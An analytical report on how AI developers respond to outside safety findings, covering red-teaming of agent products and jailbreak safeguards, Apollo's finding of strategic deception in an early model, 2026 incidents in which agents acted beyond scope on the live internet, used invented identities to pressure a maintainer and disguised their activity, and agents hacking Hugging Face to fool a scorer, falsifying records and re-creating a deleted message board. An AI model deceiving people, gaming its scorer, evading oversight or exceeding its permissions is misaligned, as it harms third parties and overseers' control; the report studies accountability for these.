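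Reports on individual models have a similar gap. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for describing chemical and biological benchmark tests. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the company drew out the model's abilities, and stating concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Even the best-documented single test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23.

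Missing details can hide a change in a model's abilities. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its older model o1. In OpenAI's version, the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The apparent lack of progress may have come from the easier format. SecureBio's recommended method appeared after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI didn't explain how its choice of format might affect the result.

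Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the STREAM researchers added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test. Still, a reader of the company's report alone would not have known that the model was roughly as good as specialists.

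The natural response to either problem is to correct or expand the report. The Belfer study's examples of mitigations all concern the model or access to it, so it is unclear whether a correction would count. A count of product fixes may therefore miss sensible responses to outside findings about a company's evidence.

The STREAM comparison covers only three reports, all older than the checklist. It also leaves out adversarial testing, so it can't show how companies report jailbreaks. Larger studies have looked at other harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) examined 186 developers' release reports and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs, and interviewed developers. They found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined in areas such as environmental impact. The Belfer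 study covers different hazards, but this result makes it less likely that thin reporting is limited to weapons risks, where companies can cite a need for secrecy.

Evaluators could also make their own reports easier to use. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard set of details to report, including the auditor's identity, the resources the auditor could access, and the arrangements for review. If every report included these details, a later study could separate tests of released products from tests of models without safeguards, which the Belfer abstract does not do.

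### Tying a measure to a problem

The Belfer researchers counted a repair only if the company connected it to a particular outside finding. *Unmitigated?*, the study of AI risk disclosure by the world's largest companies, was designed to look for a looser connection, between a protective measure and the general risk it addresses. Its researchers collected 539 documents from 200 listed companies and found that 71 of the 100 largest reported at least one protective measure. They dropped the plan to match measures to risks because companies rarely gave enough detail.

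If large companies seldom say which risk a measure addresses, it is less surprising that AI developers seldom say which tester's finding prompted a measure. This supports the view that part of the Belfer study's 86% reflects how companies write and not only what they do. The support is modest because the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, and excludes system cards, where one would most expect companies to link a measure to a finding. Also, most of the 200 companies mainly use AI and don't develop general-purpose models.

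The study also shows that company statements are hard to classify. Pairs of human readers agreed only moderately on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a repair is proportionate to a finding is surely harder. A detailed codebook may help, since *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 between an AI coder and a human on passages from company filings.

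Their study looks at documents from before and after each event, which is a more useful feature for anyone who wants to improve on a count of responses. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that would matter to investors. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had contributed to harm, and found 1,901 for which a responsible company had filings from both before and after the incident. They checked whether the filings from each period mentioned the type of risk involved.

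| Was the risk type in the filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

A researcher who read only the later filings would find the risk in 944 cases and might assume that all of them were reactions to the incident. In 845 of those cases, the company had already disclosed the risk. Researchers could study outside evaluations in the same way, by comparing a company's documented safeguards before and after each finding. They could then separate dangers the company had already guarded against from those that led to a new safeguard and those that led to nothing. This would let them estimate, rather than guess, how many of the 154 findings needed no repair.

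Specific reactions were rarer than in the Belfer study. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its risk disclosure in a way that referred to the incident's product, technology or harm, and companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents. This doesn't show that frontier developers respond better to testers than listed companies do to accidents, because SEC filings are for investors, and one incident may be too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. Companies can also fix problems whether or not their filings mention them. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

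The researchers also tested whether their matches could be coincidences, since a company that lists many risks will list some of the right ones by luck. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often the earlier filings still matched. For system failures, such as errors and security flaws, the filings matched in 62% of cases, compared with 54% after shuffling. For harms to society, such as disinformation, they matched in 1%, compared with 29% after shuffling. That gap is too large to be luck, so companies were leaving out harms to society, probably because those harms cost them little.

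A similar test could estimate how many repairs the Belfer study misses by requiring companies to credit the finding. Shuffling the findings among each developer's models would show how many apparent repairs to expect by coincidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new safeguard of the right kind followed 70 of the 154 findings within six months, and that shuffling produced 50 such matches on average. The other 20 would be a rough estimate of repairs that companies made without crediting the tester. The response rate would rise from 14% to 25%.

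The estimate wouldn't identify the 20 repairs, and it would still include flaws that the company's staff had found at the same time. It would also work badly for a developer that changed every safeguard with every release, since the shuffled matches would be as common as the real ones. But it would give a number for uncredited repairs without relying on what companies say about them.

Both disclosure studies suggest that an analysis of how companies respond to outside findings should treat each hazard separately. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies in *Unmitigated?*, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals. If companies respond to outside findings as unevenly as they disclose risks, the Belfer study's overall rate could combine a fairly good record on familiar problems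 with a very poor one on others.

### What companies say when asked

*Unmitigated?* shows the limits of asking companies to correct the record. The researchers' invitations reached 173 companies, and 16 (9%) replied. The lack of replies from the other 157 doesn't confirm that the record was complete, because many of the emails may never have reached anyone who knew about AI. The STREAM researchers had an easier task, with only three companies to contact. They sent their assessments to those companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores. The Future of Life Institute got answers from five of its nine companies. Frontier developers are few enough for researchers to approach the right people at each, so a survey about repairs should get a higher response rate than a mass mailing.

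The companies that answer may not be typical, though. All four that did not answer the institute's survey received a D- or an F for risk assessment, while all of the five that answered except Z.ai did better. Answering may have raised a company's grade, since the panel used the answers as evidence, but the pattern suggests that mostly companies with something to report would answer a survey. If so, an estimate of unpublished repairs based on their answers would be too high for the industry as a whole.

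The institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are truthful. Its document also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another. The survey asked companies who had tested their models, what ties the testers had, how much access and time they got, whether they could publish, what limits applied to their queries, and whether the company kept their data. It didn't ask what the company had changed as a result. A question about repairs would have been useful despite both problems, because the evaluator could have confirmed the answer.

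## Cases in which companies reported fixing what outsiders found

In a few cases, companies have reported their fixes without waiting to be surveyed. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that American and British government testers had found in their systems, and the repairs that followed. Other accounts, in system cards and the trade press, describe some fast and thorough repairs, though a count like the Belfer study's could easily miss several of them.

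### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had early access to the system, which helped its team understand how it worked. The team then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

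CAISI first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block their use. After further analysis, the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A tester with only a few days might have stopped at the first conclusion and reported the bugs as harmless.

CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI reported both the success rate and the repair time, and it doesn't mention a retest. The case is still good evidence that an outside finding caused a repair, because OpenAI credits CAISI with the discovery and acted so soon afterward.

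### OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, the British institute AISI began searching for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

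The first results appeared in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). AISI had started by testing an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system to test further. By September, OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in total.

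Some of those reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. It also corrected configuration errors that had let harmful material through without moderation. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to fix the problems in any single report, and it doesn't claim that every report led to a change.

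This account is more convincing than a one-off announcement because AISI kept attacking the system after OpenAI strengthened it, and so had a good chance of noticing a patch that failed. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while developing the attacks. An ordinary user who set off that many flags would probably be banned, but OpenAI had disabled its banning system for the tests.

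AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the deep access, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. AISI evidently had no great objection to those posts, but its statement doesn't repeat the judgement that OpenAI attributes to it.

OpenAI reported less clearly what it did about other outsiders' findings on the same product. Sixteen specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of their submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI writes that before release it either patched each one or decided on review that its policies allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many it patched, if any. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each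 of which got past some layers of defence but not all. OpenAI doesn't mention fixing these, though it reports FAR.AI's conclusion that the product seemed more resistant than other models FAR.AI had tested in a comparable way.

### Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and AISI also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They examined several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave them models with no, partial and full protection, along with design documents and live classifier scores. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

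Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found, and some of the fixes sound more complete than others. When it published the post, Anthropic had already patched weaknesses to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions trick a model into behaviour its designers didn't intend. It had also improved detection and filtering in response to attacks that disguised harmful requests. The testers had built an automated system that produced a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

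The biggest change followed another universal jailbreak, which the classifiers had failed to detect. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that attack. This is probably the kind of repair that "proportionate" describes in the Belfer definition, if the word means anything more than "specific". But Anthropic gives no dates and no success rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how long the weakness lasted or how well the new design works. It also credits "government red-teamers" collectively, without saying which institute found what.

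### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot publicly or internally. Anthropic quotes this advice in the model's May 2025 system card.

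Anthropic thought most of the problem came from the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model at the start of a conversation. It then found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It didn't think this was the whole explanation, and it made several changes to the training. In Anthropic's own tests with apps designed to deceive their users, early snapshots had complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. The company doesn't say how long the work took.

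It is doubtful that Apollo caused any of this. Anthropic writes that Apollo's findings largely mirrored what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot, so the company might well have retrained the model anyway. Apollo's work may have added urgency or convinced people who doubted the internal results, but the system card doesn't establish either.

Anthropic also did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. This gap matters because Anthropic's staff designed those scenarios and also made the repair. Apollo's tests had weaknesses too, since most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used invented company names that sounded like toys. Anthropic therefore considered the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still found the increase over Claude Sonnet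 3.7 highly concerning.

Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one Apollo had warned about, so it did not directly reject Apollo's advice. But without a retest, nobody could say whether Apollo would have given the same advice about the final model.

### Two cases from 2026

In June 2026, the security firm Zenity reported a flaw, which it named AgentForger, in ChatGPT Workspace Agents. The published account mentions no special access. An employee who clicked on a malicious link could have unknowingly created an AI agent inside the company that took orders from the attacker. The agent could have used any email or other apps the employee had connected to ChatGPT.

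SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* states that OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within three days, but it also dates the report to 4 June and the repair to 8 June, four days later. Those four days included a weekend, so the repair was nearly as quick as the one CAISI prompted. The article relies on Zenity's blog posts and contains no statement from OpenAI. A security firm gains publicity if a flaw sounds serious, but it has little reason to invent a repair, so Zenity's account is some evidence that OpenAI fixed the flaw.

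The other case is AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. AISI had access to a launch candidate before release, and its experts took six hours to develop the attack. OpenAI reports in the system card that it then made "several updates" to the safeguards, but doesn't describe them or say how long they took. AISI could not check the final configuration because of an error in the version it received. OpenAI makes a firmer claim in the same card about separate campaigns by other outside testers, reporting that the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that those testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

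The safeguards got stricter after that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI also states there that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks. In a later post, it attributes the wider coverage of universal jailbreaks to intensive automated testing, which had used more than 700,000 GPU hours. AISI's six-hour attack may have helped persuade the company that it needed such a programme, or the company may have planned it already.

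OpenAI's attribution is even vaguer for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. The company cites "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" together as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better, without saying how much outsiders contributed.

### The cases under the Belfer definition

The Belfer Center study counted a case only if the company documented a specific mitigation and attributed it to the finding. For each published account, the table shows whether the company met both conditions and where the finding appeared.

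| Case | Did the company describe a specific measure? | Did it credit the tester? | Where the finding appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | A fix, with no technical detail | Yes | OpenAI's post |
| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Yes, though it matched few measures to single reports | Yes | OpenAI's post and system card |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Yes for the restructuring, less clearly for the rest | Yes, jointly | Anthropic's post |
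| Apollo Research, early Claude Opus 4 | Yes, changes to training | Doubtful | Anthropic's system card |
| Zenity, AgentForger | Not in SecurityWeek's account | Not in SecurityWeek's account | Zenity's blog posts |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Only "several updates" | Yes | AISI's own results and OpenAI's system card |

The restructured classifiers and the one-day repair are the strongest candidates for documented responses. The GPT-5.5 case is less clear. OpenAI names AISI and says it changed the safeguards, which might satisfy a lenient reader, but a strict one would want to know what changed. AgentForger would not count if OpenAI published nothing about it, however good the repair was. The flaw was also in a product built around a model, so the researchers might not have counted it as a finding about a frontier model.

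The last column matters more for the study's total, because that total covers only findings in evaluators' own reports. AISI's statement of September 2025 contains no findings, so the study would have left out most of that year's government work unless the institutes published the details elsewhere. The study would have counted the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, because Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI published that result itself. The study may therefore have missed some of the best-documented repairs while including a case in which the repair remains unverified.

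The two company posts cover at least 20 weaknesses: CAISI's two, at least 13 that AISI reported to OpenAI, and Anthropic's five examples. If the study counted none of them, all 20 posed a significant risk, and the companies fixed every one and credited the testers, adding them would raise the response rate from 14% (25 of 179) to 23% (45 of 199). Even under these generous assumptions, more than three-quarters of the findings would have no documented response.

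Companies probably made other fixes that nobody could have counted. Several cybersecurity organisations tested ChatGPT Agent for weaknesses to prompt injection, and OpenAI left both the attacks and the "mitigation updates" out of its system card to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI does say that the testers' work informed its defences. This is direct evidence that some changes prompted by outsiders go unreported, but it doesn't show how many.

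OpenAI has shown that fuller reporting is possible. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with the model after further training. It then reported which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The recommendations were about method, so most would not count as findings in the Belfer study. But if companies answered safety findings in the same way, readers could at least tell whether a company had rejected a finding or had not responded to it.

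### Why some repairs were quick

Only two of the six cases include a repair time, and in both the flaw was in the software around the model. Engineers can usually correct such a flaw without retraining the model, and they can tell fairly clearly when they have finished by checking whether the attack still works. Apollo's finding, by contrast, concerned the model's general behaviour, and Anthropic needed to make several changes to training. The biological safeguards took months of repeated testing, and AISI could still break them near the end.

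Both quick repairs also protected OpenAI's own customers, who might have lost control of their accounts or data. A company has an obvious commercial reason to fix such flaws. It has less reason to hurry when the likely victims are strangers, as with a jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital's network. Two cases are far too few to test whether this affects how quickly companies act, but breaking down the Belfer findings by who would be harmed might help.

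Early access and repeated contact seem to have helped outsiders find weaknesses more than they helped companies fix them quickly. CAISI had studied ChatGPT Agent before attacking the released version, and AISI could read the monitors' reasoning. Anthropic writes that sustained collaboration uncovers more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do. But OpenAI fixed AgentForger in a few days even though Zenity apparently had no such arrangement. And AISI didn't get a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, despite its long relationship with OpenAI.

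A university group that publishes a jailbreak usually has none of these advantages. It tests the public product, may know nobody at the company, and can't tell which part of the system failed. How companies handled AISI's and CAISI's findings is therefore a poor guide to how they treated the academic findings in the Belfer sample.

Even the institutes aren't guaranteed this contact, because the collaborations are voluntary. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not be able to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

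AISI had not lost all access, though. Three days after Kelly's article, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports results from tests AISI ran before the model's release. The finding was unwelcome for OpenAI, and AISI published it under its own name, so a future count could include it.

### Relying on the company's word

The only source for most of these fixes is the company that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which collaborations to describe, and both presented them as examples for others to follow. They did not have to mention findings they had decided not to act on. OpenAI wrote that "some" of AISI's reports led to one kind of fix and "some" to another, which would be true whether it had fixed everything AISI reported or only two-thirds of it.

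An accurate report of a fix can also go out of date. A developer might patch a jailbreak in July and reintroduce the weakness in October with a new model or a change of settings. The version a tester receives can also differ from the one the public gets, as shown by the configuration error that stopped AISI from checking GPT-5.5. It is unclear from the 2025 posts whether the institutes tried their old attacks on later models, which would be a simple way to check whether the fixes had lasted.

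The two companies showed that a developer can announce a repair while keeping some details secret. They named the testers, described the weaknesses in general terms and said what they had changed. They apparently did not think this would help attackers much.

In all six cases, the company agreed that something needed fixing. Agreement is harder when the tester has turned protections off, as OpenAI stressed after its models reached the public internet during outside cyber tests in July 2026.

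## Cases in which the finding or its meaning was disputed

Outside tests and investigations produced several alarming results in 2026. The companies accepted most of the facts, and the disagreements were about what the results meant, particularly whether the model, its safeguards or the tester's set-up needed fixing.

### AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026

In late July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests hacking skills. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

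In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought several of the attempts had come close to working.

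AISI had chosen a permissive design in which agents could use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, as OpenAI explains in its reply, but contained no rule about what to do on the open internet.

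Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates may overstate the difference between the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

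AISI attributes the behavior partly to its own mistakes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and nobody had told them not to manipulate people. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going out of scope. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, and its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only afterward. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved.

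The best evidence that the fault lay partly in the model comes from runs in which an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is less sure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its use of false identities is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

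Outside experts disagreed about how to describe the incidents. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly said that people had asked a system to hack and it had done so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He noted that agents from several developers had taken unauthorised routes even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

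These views are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. Mitchell's explanation explains the hacking better than it explains the cover-up, which is harder to describe as following instructions. Hobbhahn's company earns its money by testing for deception, so he benefits somewhat if the subject seems urgent, but he also criticised AISI for not having purpose-built monitoring from the start.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who took a more cynical view, suspecting that disclosures Anthropic and OpenAI had made a few days before AISI's were advertising. That suspicion doesn't fit AISI well, since it sells no models and its disclosure made its own precautions look poor.

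### Irregular's misconfigured tests

According to OpenAI, the source for this whole account, Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident in a set of hacking exercises that Irregular had meant to isolate from the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular has found no damage beyond the site's own data.

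As far as the model could tell, the real site was the target it was supposed to attack. The incident is therefore evidence of what the model can do, but very little evidence of whether it respects limits. Retraining the model would make no sense. Irregular needed to check that its test environment was isolated, and it could have given the target one of the addresses that internet standards reserve for testing.

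Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. So one person's configuration mistake can produce adverse results about several companies. A researcher who counted these results separately, as the Belfer study counts findings, would record several failures to respond, even though only the tester had anything to fix.

### What the companies and testers promised

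OpenAI replied publicly on 4 August, a day after AISI told it what had happened. The company confirmed its model's two actions and wrote that the test conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. AISI had already conceded that nobody can buy these models in the configurations it used. The companies' defence is therefore accurate, but it is unclear how much it excuses.

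The undertakings that followed vary a good deal in how easily an outsider could check them.

| Who | Undertaking | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Finer network controls in its cyber ranges, with internet access only where staff can justify it | Yes, if later reports describe the set-up |
| AISI | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run | Yes, if later reports describe the set-up |
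| AISI | Checks that tasks are solvable, and an audit of past evaluations | Only if AISI publishes the results |
| AISI | An independent review by METR | Yes, once METR publishes, though the two had not yet agreed the scope |
| OpenAI | A review of how it approves and supervises outside tests | Only if OpenAI publishes the outcome |
| OpenAI | Meetings with AI institutes, evaluators and other developers | Partly, through the participants |
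| Irregular | A white paper on running cyber tests safely | Yes, once Irregular publishes it |

AISI's promises are the most specific. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, so extending them to the cyber ranges should have been manageable. Its September results on GPT-6 Astra came from simulations, which is consistent with keeping such tests away from real people but doesn't show that the new controls and live monitoring were working. By the time OpenAI wrote about it, Irregular had paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the test environment, though OpenAI doesn't describe them.

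OpenAI's promise is mostly a list of subjects, including how it identifies risky evaluations, how it weighs requests to lower safeguards, and when a tester must stop. The company gave no date beyond "the coming weeks" and did not commit to changing anything or publishing its decisions, so it could keep the promise without outsiders noticing any difference.

OpenAI's post also contains no promise to change GPT-5.6 Sol. It names AISI as the source of the finding, but a review of procedures is hardly a specific mitigation. If the Belfer researchers included this case, they probably classified it as a finding without a qualifying response. That classification seems right for the unauthorised actions, but it would be harsh on OpenAI if applied to the test environment, which AISI was responsible for fixing.

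### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Earlier in July, OpenAI had lost control of agents while running its own test with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software through known vulnerabilities. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that they had been trying to get the test solutions. It then invited staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior.

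Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came to a somewhat different view of the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks they couldn't solve. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to attack through the intended vulnerability.

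The fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by guarding the answers better. If they were trying to fool the scorer, OpenAI also needs to remove impossible tasks and train its models not to cheat when they are stuck. At least 7% of the agents whose records the team examined had falsified parts of those records, though only in small experiments.

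OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The team had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added, about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and how they worked together. The agreement excluded several other matters:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, including message boards that agents had used in training since May
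- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs worked

The last exclusion matters most for judging how a company responds to a finding, because the outsiders could explain what went wrong but had no mandate to check the remedy. There was reason to check it. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's own researchers told a security conference in August that the company had at one point rebuilt the affected system, revoked credentials and deleted the message board, but the agents had then re-created the board by another method. The public account of the repairs is OpenAI's own 37-page report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as covering events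 before and after the attack. The METR team did not see that report before publication.

The team also could not examine how quickly OpenAI had noticed the activity. OpenAI's July post says its security team discovered it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and the company realising that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff saw strange traffic before they understood it.

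OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. This unusual admission makes the report easier to trust on the facts, but it also confirms that METR has to consider its relationship with the company it is investigating.

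The team also had only six days on site and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI responded well on access to data. It first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader search. The team revised its report substantially as a result. A count of model changes or new safeguards would not include this response, although it came within about two weeks and improved what the public learned.

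Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the work itself. On the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also appeared, one reader blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive conditions and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes, with legislation if companies won't agree. The complaint about scope is fair, but the suggestion of concealment is less so, since OpenAI let the team publish the terms and the investigators listed the gaps. METR has since gained longer-term access inside AI companies, which may ease the shortage of time.

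### The covert chatbot tests

In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried to get the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about explosives and the other two to one about the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, the same day as the Belfer study, concludes that all four produced feasible information that could help someone carry out an attack. The information wasn't new, but each platform assembled it in less than 12 hours, when it would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

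The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that they began with prompts from published research, all of which failed, and then improvised. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without success. They then checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with specialists, including a bomb squad commander. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, and it did not claim that the attack would succeed. Some of the output contained mistakes, such as a date when nothing was happening at the proposed target.

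Accounts differ on whether the safeguards "failed". GAO's written summary does not use the word. According to the summary, the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removed text and suspended accounts, and the investigators got around them with common techniques. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, also write that investigators bypassed safeguards. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, writes that guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans. GAO's Kevin Walsh told reporters that the safeguards had failed in a single test of each company, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage.

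The accounts agree on what happened but measure it differently. A count of individual replies shows many refusals and suggests that the safeguards mostly worked, while a count of conversations in which the user eventually got a plan suggests that they failed four times out of four. OpenAI counted replies. It told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. If those three contained the dangerous parts, OpenAI has a narrow problem to fix. If the plan came together from replies that were each acceptable, the weakness lies in judging messages one at a time, and correcting three of them would change little. The safeguards are meant to stop people from getting such help, so whether the user got a plan is the better measure, and "failed" is a fair description of how they performed in these four conversations.

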